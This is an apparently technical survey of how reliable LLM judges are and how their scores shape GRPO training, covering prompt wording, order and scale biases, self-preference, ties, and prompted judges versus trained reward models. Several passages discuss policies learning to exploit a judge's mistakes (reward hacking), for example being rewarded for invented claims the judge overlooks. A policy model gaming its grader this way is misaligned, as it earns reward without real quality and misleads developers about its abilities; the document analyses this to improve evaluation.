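Bellibatlu and colleagues separated the effect of wording from noise. They had 25 judges grade 880 items, each with two differently worded instructions, and also repeated the prompts unchanged. One pair of instructions differed mainly in asking whether a statement was "factually correct" or "accurate". Compared with repeating the same prompt, rewording it lowered agreement by an average of 18.1 points for rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, 5.7 for judging factual accuracy, 4.5 for choosing the better response and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant passage. Claude Haiku repeated 99.8% of its coherence ratings when the prompt stayed the same and 79.2% when the wording changed.

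Subtracting a judge's agreement rate with reworded prompts from its rate with identical prompts can make a noisy judge look insensitive to wording. DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeated only 74.2% of its coherence ratings with an identical prompt and 72.0% with a reworded one. The difference is small because the ratings already varied so much between identical runs. The researchers therefore draw no conclusion about a judge on any task where its identical runs agree less than 90% of the time.

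*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats a fully reworded prompt as a new measuring instrument that needs its own validation, so it tests the judge only with small changes to the prompt, such as typos, line breaks and synonyms. That is reasonable for a developer who will use one fixed prompt throughout. But if two equally sensible prompts produce different verdicts, at least one of them produces errors, and repeated runs may never reveal them.

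A developer can reduce the effect of any one wording by averaging scores over several. On three sets of human ratings in Subasic and colleagues' study, scores from the best single prompt had correlations of 0.44 to 0.49 with the ratings, and the average over five wordings had correlations of 0.54 or 0.55. The researchers did not compare this with five runs of one wording, so some of the gain may come from averaging rather than from varying the prompt.

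### Changing the order or the scale

When a judge grades several criteria in one call, their order affects the scores. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) had six open models rate short stories on six criteria and news summaries on four, all from 1 to 5. They changed only the order of the criteria. A criterion's position had a statistically significant effect on its score in 58 of 60 tests. The average gap between a criterion's best and worst position was 0.2 to 0.5 points, depending on the judge and the texts, and the largest was 0.8.

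The order in which a prompt lists the score levels also affects the scores. If the order of the five levels varies, an unbiased judge should choose each position 20% of the time. On the news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31% of the time and the first 12%. GPT-OSS-20B was biased toward the first position. Telling judges to ignore the order made almost no difference, but giving them a worked example for each end of the scale reduced the bias by about a third.

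These effects can change which answer gets the highest rating. Xu and colleagues had judges rate four answers to each prompt ten times with the score levels in a different order each time, and ten times with them in the usual order. The answer with the highest average rating differed between the two methods on 15% to 41% of prompts. Using ten different orders also improved agreement with people. Repeating the usual order ten times gave only 8% of that improvement, because the temperature was zero and the runs barely differed. Three different orders gave 70% of it, and five gave 87%. So a developer who collects several ratings of each answer should shuffle the score levels each time.

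*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) also reversed and reworded rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Scores tended to shift more with methods that relied directly on the rubric's raw text, but the methods differed less when the rubric was simple.

It is less clear which score scale is most consistent. For five of Xu and colleagues' six judges, the preference for certain positions was weakest with three or five levels, and stronger with two or nine. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that wording affected ratings from 1 to 5 more than choices between two options. This was still true after they collapsed the ratings into two groups, so the number of levels can't be the whole explanation. Subasic and colleagues found that judges gave identical verdicts across wordings more often on yes-or-no questions (32%) than on rating scales (14%). But after correcting for chance, agreement was lower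 on yes-or-no questions (a kappa of 0.21) than on rating scales (0.28). Separate met-or-not-met verdicts are therefore not necessarily consistent just because each has only two possible answers.

If the judge compares two answers, the developer should also swap their order and check whether the judge still picks the same one. Jayarao and colleagues did this on a sample of RewardBench pairs. Qwen3-4B kept its choice 83% of the time with thinking off and 91% with it on. On the hard chat pairs, the figures were 73% and 80%. A common remedy is to run both orders and record a tie if the judge picks a different answer each time.

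### Using another judge or a newer version

Two judges can rank answers about equally well and still give very different scores. In Sunkavalli's study, Llama 3.3 70B graded the Portuguese essays 30 points higher than the human reference scores on average, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded them 189 points lower. Their correlations with the human scores were almost the same, at 0.50 and 0.53. A developer who chose between them by correlation would not notice the 219-point difference.

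Trained people differ much less in severity than the judges do. On four sets of English essays, two human raters' average scores were about 1% of the scale apart, while the gap between the highest and lowest averages among eleven judges was 15% to 33% of the scale, depending on the set. A range tends to widen with more raters, but the judges' standard deviation was also 8 to 15 times that of the human raters.

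Differences in severity matter most when a score has a fixed meaning, such as a pass mark. If the pass mark for the Portuguese essays were 600, 56% of all the essays would pass on their human scores but fail on the scores from Amazon's Nova Lite, one of the strictest judges. Sunkavalli used 100 human-scored essays to correct each judge's average, which reduced this figure to 10%. But another 16% of all the essays then passed on Nova Lite's scores and failed on the human ones. The correction shifts all of a judge's scores by the same amount, so it cannot fix errors that vary from essay to essay.

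Changing the judge can also change the conclusions drawn from a comparison. In *Autorubric*'s test of research agents, OpenAI's agent scored 0.62 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and 0.77 with Gemini 3 Flash. Both judges ranked Google's agent first, but its lead over OpenAI's was statistically significant only with Claude.

A new version of a judge can differ from the old one as much as separate models differ from each other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the Portuguese essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, and Nova 2 Lite graded them 125 points higher than Nova Lite. Claude Opus 4.6 graded them only 19 points lower than Opus 4.5. If a provider made a change like the one from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 in the middle of a project, a developer comparing models tested before and after it could mistake harsher grading for a drop in quality.

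Sunkavalli recommends regrading a fixed set of answers on a schedule to detect such changes. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the study's five version changes at least 86% of the time, but the small change between the Opus models required about 100. Access to a model can also end without much warning. One provider withdrew Claude Sonnet 4 during the study, before the model had graded the English essays. Developers can avoid both problems by storing an open model's weights.

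### Length, tone and formatting

Some judges favour features that have little to do with quality, and length is the best-measured of these. Jayarao and colleagues had a model lengthen the worse answer in each pair, using only pairs with a verifiable correct answer. With thinking off, Qwen3-4B kept its original verdict on 88% of reasoning pairs but only 59% of hard chat pairs. Thinking raised these figures to 95% and 72%.

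A judge can be right to prefer a longer answer. In the human votes that Bellibatlu and colleagues used, people chose the longer response about 70% of the time. Longer answers often contain more useful information, so a correlation between length and score doesn't prove that a judge is biased. Padding an answer is a better test of bias because it adds words without adding anything the user needs.

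Confident tone and formatting need the same kind of test. Zhang and colleagues' difficult pairs included worse answers that were longer, better formatted or more confident, but a judge's accuracy on that mixture can't show how much each feature contributed to its errors. A developer can edit one feature at a time and regrade. To test tone, the developer could take a lease summary that says the landlord "may" keep the deposit for unpaid rent and change "may" to "may, without any doubt,". To test formatting, the developer could turn the paragraphs into bullet points with headings and keep every sentence the same. If the rubric doesn't mention tone or layout, any consistent change in the score is bias.

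### Preference for its own answers

Judges also tend to be more lenient toward their own answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether separate true-or-false criteria prevent this. Twelve models answered the same prompts and judged one another's answers as well as their own. The researchers looked only at criteria that an answer failed and calculated

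$$\text{self-preference ratio} = \frac{\text{false-credit rate on the judge's own answers}}{\text{average false-credit rate on unrelated models' answers}}$$

The ratio divides the rate at which a judge wrongly passes its own failures by the rate at which it wrongly passes failures from models outside its family. If those rates are 15% and 10%, the ratio is 1.5. A judge that is equally lenient toward all models has a ratio of 1.

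Some self-preference remained even when a program could determine the correct verdict. On IFEval, a set of prompts with instructions such as "no commas", 11 of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. The effect was larger on LiveCodeBench, where judges decided whether code would pass particular tests. The ratio there was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6.0 for GPT-OSS-120B and 20 for GPT-5.

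GPT-5's ratio is so high partly because GPT-5 rarely gave false credit to other models, and 97% of its verdicts were correct overall. The errors in its own programs might also have been harder to spot, so the researchers grouped the programs by how difficult they were to judge. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and fell to zero in the easiest. These ratios could arise even if the judge does not recognise and favour its own work, because a model that misunderstands a problem while writing the code may misunderstand it in the same way while judging.

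True-or-false criteria reduced self-preference compared with direct comparisons between two answers, but didn't eliminate it. These criteria had no clear advantage over asking for a single overall score. Grading one criterion at a time produced slightly more self-preference than grading all the criteria in one call. A majority vote of five judges from different families reduced self-preference further, but some remained.

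HealthBench gave Pombal and colleagues no known correct verdicts, so they compared each judge with the majority verdict of five judges. After they allowed for each judge's general strictness, GPT-5 gave its own answers a bonus of 4.6 points out of 100, and Gemma 3 4B gave its own a bonus of 10.9. But Llama 4 Maverick, with a ratio of 0.71, was stricter with its own answers. Across the judges, self-preference was stronger on negative criteria and on topics such as communication and emergency referrals, and weaker on instruction-following.

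A developer can reduce the risk by choosing a judge from a different family than the policy. Switching to a trained reward model might not help. Malik and colleagues compared reward models on 977 prompts and found that each tended to rank answers from the model it was built on, or from related models, higher than other reward models did.

### Tied ratings

A judge can also look consistent because it rarely distinguishes between answers. One that gives every lease summary a 7 would be perfectly consistent. When Malik and colleagues asked prompted judges to rate four answers separately from 1 to 10, the judges tended to give several of the four the same rating. The benchmark allows for ties by giving partial credit. A judge gets half a point if the correct answer ties for first with one other, and a quarter if all four tie.

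Training loses signal even when only some of the answers in a group tie, because the policy can't learn which of the tied answers is better. Suppose four lease summaries score 7, 7, 7 and 8. GRPO gives the 8 an advantage of 1.73 and each 7 an advantage of −0.58. If one of the summaries that scored 7 explains who pays for repairs and the other two don't, training still discourages all three equally.

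Ratings of 7, 7, 7 and 8 produce exactly the same values as ratings of 2, 2, 2 and 7, so a lead of one point has as much influence as a lead of five. If the judge gave the 8 by chance and would not repeat it, the update is just as large but rewards nothing useful.

Some ties are correct, however. "Red" and "green" are equally good answers to a request for a colour of the rainbow, an example that Malik and colleagues use to test whether reward models score equally good answers differently. Before training, a developer can count how often the judge gives the policy's answers the same score and have people check a sample of those ties. If they regularly find that one answer is better, the judge needs more specific criteria or a finer score, such as the expected rating described earlier.

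## Using the score as a training reward

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) uses the judge's scores to update the policy's weights. It compares the policy's answers within a group, so the effect of each score depends partly on the other answers in that group.

### GRPO step by step

For each prompt, the algorithm goes through five steps:

1. The policy writes a group of answers, often 8, 16 or 32.
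2. The judge grades each answer, and a program turns the verdicts into a reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward.
4. It divides each difference by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards typically lie from their mean. The result is the answer's advantage.
5. It adjusts the policy's weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

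For $G$ answers with rewards $r_1$ to $r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}, \qquad \bar r = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j - \bar r)^2}$$

The four lease summaries scored earlier have rewards of 0.85, 0.65, 0.60 and 0.90. Their mean is 0.75 and their standard deviation 0.127.

| Summary | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
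|---|---|---|---|
| A: accurate and short, omits repairs | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| B: covers everything, invents an obligation | 0.65 | −0.10 | −0.78 |
| C: accurate and short, omits notice and repairs | 0.60 | −0.15 | −1.18 |
| D: accurate and complete, too long | 0.90 | 0.15 | 1.18 |

Training therefore makes summaries like D and A more likely and summaries like B and C less likely.

Most versions of the algorithm limit how far one update can go. Let $\rho$ be the new probability of a token divided by its probability when the policy wrote the answer. For each token, the algorithm maximises

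$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big)$$

where "clip" keeps $\rho$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and the policy gave the word "two" a probability of 0.50 when it wrote D's sentence about the notice period. The update gains by raising that probability to 0.60, but gains nothing by raising it further.

Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. Summary B states the rent correctly, but the update discourages that sentence as much as the invented obligation. The effect on the rent sentence should mostly cancel over many groups, because good summaries also state the rent, but learning is slower.

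In *Grad2Reward*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) try to assign credit more precisely by calculating how much each token contributed to the judge's verdict and dividing the reward accordingly. A policy with 1.5 billion parameters scored 44.5 on HealthBench with this method and 39.5 with ordinary GRPO. The method needs access to the judge's internal calculations, so the developer has to run the judge directly.

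### What a wrong verdict does

Suppose the judge overlooks the invented obligation in summary B. B's reward rises from 0.65 to 0.90, and every advantage in the group changes.

| Summary | Advantage with correct verdicts | Advantage with one false credit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| B | −0.78 | 0.70 |
| C | −1.18 | −1.71 |
| D | 1.18 | 0.70 |

The update now encourages B, which contains the false claim, as strongly as the best summary and more than twice as strongly as A, which is accurate. The judge graded A, C and D correctly, but their advantages changed too, because the mean and standard deviation depend on B's score.

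Random errors can also distort a single group. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, work out how much noise reaches the reward if the errors on different criteria are independent. If each criterion's verdict has an error variance of $\tau^2$, the weighted score has a variance of

$$\frac{\tau^2}{M_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j w_j\right)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

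where $M_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of criteria. The lease weights of 5, 5, 3, 5 and 2 give 400/88, or about 4.5. If the judge gets 10% of its verdicts wrong at random, each verdict has a standard deviation of 0.3 and the score one of about 0.14. That is larger than the 0.127 separating the four summaries, so the judge could easily rank them in the wrong order.

Such errors largely cancel over thousands of groups because they favour different kinds of answer each time. But if the judge regularly overlooks invented obligations, each group pushes the policy in the same direction. Mahmoud and colleagues found that false credit can then become more common as training continues.

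A failed judge call can do even more damage. Bhattarai and colleagues assign a reward of 0 when their program can't read the judge's output. If that happened to summary D, its advantage would fall from 1.18 to −1.66, while B and C would get positive advantages.

### Small differences and ties

Dividing by the standard deviation makes a small lead count as much as a large one, as the ratings of 7, 7, 7 and 8 showed. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, drops the division because dividing gives too much influence to questions whose answers all score about the same. Without the division, a summary that scored 0.85 when three others scored 0.80 would have an advantage of 0.04, compared with 0.15 for D.

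*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) measures ties by the share of a group's answer pairs that have identical rewards. Its example is a group of eight answers in which six score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0. Fifteen of the 28 pairs (53.6%) are tied. GRPO would give each of the six tied answers an advantage of 0.47 and the worst answer −2.56, so the policy would mainly learn to avoid the worst answer.

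The Olmo developers discard groups in which every reward is the same and have the policy answer more prompts until the batch is full. For one of their models, they also removed prompts that it already answered correctly more than 62.5% of the time.

### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal and colleagues published the best-known test of rubric rewards in July 2025. They trained two policies from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, one on about 20,000 medical prompts and the other on about 20,000 science prompts. GPT-4o-mini was the judge. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the science rubrics, both from reference answers, with an average of 7.5 criteria per prompt. The policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and training ran for 300 steps on one machine with eight processors.

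They compared five rewards:

- a holistic score from 1 to 10, with no rubric
- a holistic score based on a comparison with a reference answer
- a general rubric of four criteria, such as concise and factually correct, for every prompt
- a prompt-specific rubric with fixed weights
- a prompt-specific rubric from which the judge chose one overall score

The last reward produced the best results overall. Compared with the plain holistic score, it raised the policy's result by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. These gains are relative, so 31% would take a score of 24% to about 31%. The last reward was only slightly better than the holistic score with a reference answer. The general rubric did worse than the prompt-specific ones. Gunjal and colleagues attribute this to the general rubric not capturing each prompt's particular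 requirements and common mistakes.

A second experiment helps separate the effect of the rubric from the effect of the reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4 |
| Holistic score | 23.9 |
| Holistic score with a reference answer | 31.7 |
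| Machine-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0 |
| Machine-written rubric, with a reference answer | 35.9 |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8 |

Giving the judge a reference answer raised the score by 7.8 points, and giving it a rubric written without one raised the score by 8.1. The difference was only 0.3 points, though Gunjal and colleagues describe even their weakest rubric method as significantly better than the reference answer alone. A rubric written from a reference answer raised the score by about 4 points more than either. A developer who already has good reference answers can therefore get much of the benefit without writing rubrics.

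The physicians' rubrics did no better than the machine-written ones, although the test used physicians' criteria. But the 1.1-point difference may be chance, because what appears to be the same set-up scored 35.9% in this comparison and 37.2% in another. In the second comparison, some of the rubric's refinements brought no benefit. Removing the criteria about common mistakes left the score at 37.2%, and removing the importance labels raised it to 38.8%. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%.

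Which model wrote the rubrics made a modest difference. Without reference answers, rubrics from six models produced policies that scored between 31.1% and 34.2%. GPT-4o's rubrics led to the highest score, but those from Qwen's 7-billion-parameter model did better than those from its 32-billion-parameter model.

Gunjal and colleagues also varied the judge, using machine-written medical rubrics for training. The scores of the resulting policies, in percent, were:

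| Judge | With rubric | Holistic score only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9 | 25.3 |
| Qwen-32B | 26.2 | 25.4 |
| Qwen-14B | 25.0 | 24.9 |
| Qwen-7B | 26.7 | 22.0 |

The rubric helped the smallest judge most, by 4.7 points, and made almost no difference with Qwen-14B. Each combination has only one reported policy, so it is hard to know how much of this pattern would recur.

The main weakness of the study is that GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench results. If the policy learned to write answers that GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepts, those answers would raise its test score too. The physicians' criteria reduce this risk, but the same judge still decided whether answers met them. The policies trained on holistic scores had the same judge, so they had a similar opportunity to exploit its mistakes. The GPQA-Diamond results are more independent of the judge because the correct answers are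 known, but the improvement there was much smaller.

### A judge that sees the source document

Bhattarai and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory gave the judge information that the policy didn't have. They started with roughly 100,000 scientific and technical documents and used GPT-OSS-120B to write questions about them, each with a rubric of 5 to 10 weighted criteria. The policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, received only the question, while the judge, a frozen GPT-OSS-20B, also received the passage the question was based on.

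The judge could check facts against the passage instead of relying on its own knowledge. The policy didn't see the passage, so it had to answer from what it had learned and couldn't earn points by copying. A lease summariser would need a different arrangement because it has to see the lease.

On questions held back from training, the policy's average score rose from 26.1% to 71.7%. Training the same model to imitate answers drawn from the documents raised the score only to 41.8%. However, GPT-OSS-20B was the judge in both training and this test. The researchers had not compared its verdicts with those of people or other judges, so they say the result can't rule out that the policy learned to exploit this judge.

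They also tested the policy on four benchmarks with known answers.

| Benchmark | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.5 | 85.4 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 50.1 | 52.9 |
| GPQA Main (science) | 25.2 | 33.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond (harder science) | 24.2 | 32.3 |

These gains don't depend on the judge's assessment. Bhattarai and colleagues suggest that the science questions improved most because they resemble the training task. But the original model did no better than guessing on GPQA, which offers four options per question. It may have had trouble with the test's format, so some of the gain could come from following instructions more reliably. The researchers trained only one policy, so they could not measure how much the results vary between runs.

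### Checking the gains with another judge

*Autorubric* reports a much smaller run, checked with a second judge. The run trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 321 prompts from AdvancedIF, each with about seven expert-written criteria. Gemini 3 Flash graded the answers in groups of eight, which cost about $12 for all 50 training steps.

With Gemini as the judge, the score on 81 other prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795 by step 25. That checkpoint was the best of ten tested and was chosen using the same 81 prompts, so the gain is probably somewhat inflated. GPT-5.4-mini then graded new answers from the original and trained models at 0.772 and 0.795, a gain of 0.023 that was not statistically significant ($p = 0.243$). The number of answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30 under Gemini's grading and from 25 to 26 under GPT-5.4-mini's. Because both the judge and the answers changed, the comparison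 can't show how much of the original gain depended on Gemini.

After step 25 the policy got worse, and by step 45 its score on the 81 prompts had fallen to 0.629. Its score on the training prompts also fell, from 0.825 in the third pass to 0.698 in the fifth. Reward hacking would normally raise the training score, so this looks more like unstable training. Regular tests of checkpoints showed the decline, but the usual measure of drift from the starting model did not, because it stayed very low throughout.

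Larger gains have held up better under other judges. *How2Everything* (2026) trained three models to write instructions for everyday procedures, using a purpose-built judge, How2Judge. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not used in training, graded the models before and after training. The table shows the gains in points.

| Policy | How2Judge | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.2 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
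| Qwen3-8B | 10.1 | 8.8 | 8.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 10.6 | 11.1 | 6.8 |

The outside judges measured a smaller gain than How2Judge in five of six comparisons, but most of the improvement remained. Gemini gave much lower scores overall, so its gains were smaller in points but larger relative to the starting scores. Its score for Qwen3-4B rose from 15.7 before training to 24.8 after, an increase of 59%, compared with 44% under How2Judge.

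The training judge doesn't have to be stronger than the policy. Zhang, Lu and colleagues used a frozen copy of the starting policy as the judge and graded the results with two larger models. With ordinary GRPO, Qwen2.5-1.5B's HealthBench score rose from 32.2 to 39.5 under a Qwen3 grader and from 28.1 to 32.4 under a Mistral grader. Llama-3.1-8B gained 2.3 points under the Qwen3 grader but only 0.3 under the Mistral grader, so a developer who used only the Qwen3 grader would not know that the gain nearly disappears under another grader.

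They also tried larger training judges with their token-by-token method, but replacing the 1.5-billion-parameter judge with Qwen3-30B raised the HealthBench score only from 44.5 to 45.9. By contrast, *Judging the Judges* found substantial differences between policies trained with five different judges. The value of a stronger judge probably depends on how hard the criteria are to check and how much the policy can still improve.

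### What laboratories report

Model developers use prompted judges mainly for tasks that a program can't check. The Olmo developers used programs to check mathematics, code and precise instructions. For general chat, they used Qwen3-32B as the judge, with thinking turned off, and asked it for a quality score between 0 and 1. The judge saw a reference answer when one existed and otherwise graded the answer alone. Chat made up about 20% of the training prompts for the reasoning models and 29% for the ordinary instruction-following models.

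This is the simplest form of prompted judging, in which the judge gives a holistic score without a list of criteria for each prompt. Gunjal and colleagues' results suggest that such a score works much better when the judge has a reference answer, and that prompt-specific rubrics might improve it further.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, used rubrics more extensively, but its judge was not frozen. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), Kimi K2 compared pairs of its own answers on open-ended tasks such as creative writing. It applied three kinds of rubric: core rubrics for the company's general values, prescriptive rubrics meant to prevent reward hacking, and rubrics its staff wrote for particular situations. The developers first used preference data to train the model to judge, then kept updating the judge during reinforcement learning with results from tasks that have checkable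 answers.

The updates are meant to adjust the judge's standards as the policy improves. A frozen judge can't adapt in this way, but its fixed standards let a developer compare scores from the beginning and end of training. With K2's method, a change in the score could come from the policy, the judge or both.

To check whether K2 followed instructions, its developers used programs for requirements such as length and a judge for requirements that needed interpretation. They added a separate check for answers that claimed to follow an instruction but didn't.

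Moonshot extended the method in its next model. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes "generative reward models", which are language models that score answers against the company's criteria. Moonshot used them for chat, coding agents, search agents and agents that produce documents or designs. They rate qualities such as helpfulness, level of detail and visual appeal, and their scores supplement the rewards from exact checks. Moonshot used several alternative rubrics for different kinds of task so that the policy couldn't adapt to just one. It also used the earlier K2 model to check answers to visual puzzles.

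A judge's score can also be one part of an answer's reward. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains agents to write research reports, combines four scores:

$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{rubric}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{citations}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{search}}$$

GRPO responds only to score differences within a group, so these weights don't directly determine how much each part influences training. Once every report has the correct format, the format score adds the same 0.2 to each and no longer affects which reports the update favours. If the reports still differ in their citations, citations can matter more than the rubric despite their smaller weight.

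### What the judge costs

If the judge grades each answer in one call, the number of calls per training step is the number of prompts times the number of answers per prompt. Bhattarai and colleagues used 64 prompts with 32 answers each, so every step required 2,048 calls. They ran 32 judge processes in parallel, but judging still took most of the training time. Grading each of the 5 to 10 criteria separately would have taken 10,240 to 20,480 calls per step.

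Writing a rubric is a smaller expense because a developer pays for it only once. Bhattarai and colleagues therefore used a larger model to write the rubrics and a smaller one to judge.

Comparing answers in pairs costs much more as the group grows, because the judge has to compare each answer with every other one.

| Answers per prompt | Calls, one answer at a time | Calls, every pair once | Calls, every pair in both orders |
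|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 28 | 56 |
| 16 | 16 | 120 | 240 |
| 32 | 32 | 496 | 992 |

Doubling the number of answers per prompt doubles the number of grading calls if each answer is graded alone, but roughly quadruples it if every pair is compared. With 64 prompts and 32 answers to each, comparing every pair in both orders would take 63,488 calls per step. *JudgeLM* (2023), which describes a family of fine-tuned judges, avoids this growth by having the judge rank several answers in one call. That works only if all the answers fit in the judge's prompt, which could be difficult with long reports.

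Judging answers can take less compute than generating them. The reasoning models in *Olmo 3* wrote more than 10,000 tokens per answer on average, and only a fifth of their prompts needed a judge. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the developers used 20 machines to generate text and 8 to update the weights. A typical training step took about 1,000 seconds. The update took 125 of those, and most of the rest was spent waiting for the policy to finish its answers.

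## Choosing between a prompted judge and a trained reward model

A trained reward model can do the same job as a prompted judge and is often smaller. The choice between them depends on how accurately each one grades, how good a policy it trains, how well it resists exploitation and how much it costs.

### Accuracy on general benchmarks

A small trained reward model has the highest average score in the results that Malik and colleagues report for RewardBench 2, a general test with 1,865 prompts. About 70% of the prompts came from real users and had not appeared in earlier benchmarks. In five of the six domains, the grader must rank one correct answer above three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. The sixth domain, ties, tests whether the grader gives equally good answers similar scores.

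An 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2 ranked first. The table compares its scores with those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best general-purpose model among the prompted judges.

| Domain | Skywork-Reward-V2 (trained) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (prompted) |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Mathematics | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Focus | 98.4 | 80.5 |
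| Ties | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Average | 84.1 | 79.5 |

Without the focus domain, Skywork's lead would shrink from 4.6 points to 2.0. The wrong answers in that domain respond to a slightly altered version of the prompt, so they read well but miss what the user asked. Gemini was 12.2 points ahead in mathematics, probably because it can work through a problem before choosing, whereas the reward model has to produce its score in one step.

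Malik and colleagues had each judge pick the best of the four answers and, with a separate prompt, rate each answer alone, then kept the better result. But the judges had no prompt-specific rubric, and better instructions can raise a judge's score by more than the gap between Skywork and Gemini. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained 18.5 points from Yue and colleagues' domain instructions. Its score of 86.8% is higher than Skywork's average, if the scores are comparable.

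Trained reward models do best when their developers have a lot of preference data. *Human-AI Curation Synergy* describes how people verify some annotations and language models use these as guidance to sort a pool of 40 million preference pairs. Reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, trained on 26 million of those pairs, scored highest on seven benchmarks and beat models that write their assessments as text. Few developers could collect that much data, so most would have to use a reward model that someone else had trained.

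### Long answers and specialised subjects

On long answers, neither kind of grader has a clear lead. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 graders on answers averaging about 3,000 tokens. A Skywork reward model with 3 billion parameters scored 74.9 overall, GPT-4.1 74.6 and Claude Opus 4 74.4. Skywork came out slightly ahead of GPT-4.1 because of its lead in question answering (87.5 to 58.0). GPT-4.1 was well ahead on answers that draw on retrieved documents (70.6 to 57.3) and on chat (80.5 to 72.8). On mathematical reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 90.2, while most reward models scored around 70.

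Language models supplied the labels for everything except reasoning. GPT-4o scored the answers and Gemini 2.5 Pro confirmed the preferences, so the benchmark partly measures agreement with those two models.

The judges got these scores when they saw all the candidate answers together and picked the best. When they scored each answer alone, as judges usually do in GRPO, GPT-4.1 fell from 74.6 to 53.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 73.6 to 40.8. The researchers attribute the drop to tied ratings, which the benchmark counts as errors. Expected ratings would break many ties, so the drop overstates the problem. But a reward model rarely produces ties, because its scores can take any value.

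The researchers also inserted false or harmful statements into answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. GPT-4o missed more of these statements as the answers grew longer, and it did worst when they were in the middle of the answer. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model was less affected by length but did best when the statement was near the end. The test covered only one model of each kind, both from 2024, so newer models may behave differently.

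Prompted judges have a much clearer advantage in law. *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) contains 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal tasks, which range from reciting statutes to drafting indictments. Legal annotators wrote a rubric for each query, a program or a language model scored the answers, and people then checked every preference. The graders in the main test saw only the query and the two answers. The table gives the percentage accuracy of seven of these graders.

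| Grader | Type | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Prompted judge | 86.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | Prompted judge | 83.7 |
| Qwen3-Nemotron-8B-BRRM | Judge fine-tuned to write verdicts | 78.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Trained reward model | 78.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Prompted judge | 75.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Trained reward model | 70.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Prompted judge | 67.4 |

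The reward model that led RewardBench 2 scored 70.9 here, while a prompted Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters scored 74.9. The researchers suggest that general preference data transfers poorly to law.

Training still helped when the models were the same size. The Skywork model built on Qwen3-8B scored about 2.5 points higher than Qwen3-8B with a prompt, and the one built on Llama 3.1 scored about 3.5 points higher than its prompted counterpart. The best prompted judges show how well a developer can do without training anything, but their lead doesn't show that prompting is a better method than training, because they are probably much larger than any of these reward models.

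Reference answers raised the judges' accuracy further. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 91.8% with one, and Qwen3-14B went from 77.8% to 86.1%. When judges wrote their own rubrics first, accuracy changed by about a point or less for most of them, but Kimi K2.5 fell from 80.7% to 71.8%.

Training a reward model specifically for law did not reliably make it more accurate than prompting the same model. The training data were about 39,000 pairs of answers that GPT-5.2 had scored against reference answers. A conventional reward model built on Qwen3-8B reached 73.0% accuracy, less than the 75.7% that Qwen3-8B reached with a prompt alone. A version trained to write verdicts reached 79.0%, but the original Qwen3-8B reached 82.3% when given a reference answer. Training helped the weaker Qwen2.5-7B more, with the conventional method raising its accuracy from 65.8% to 72.6%.

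Prompted judges are also among the best graders of material that mixes text and images, though they are far from reliable. According to *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reach 66% to 75% accuracy, compared with more than 90% for people.

### Whether a more accurate grader trains a better policy

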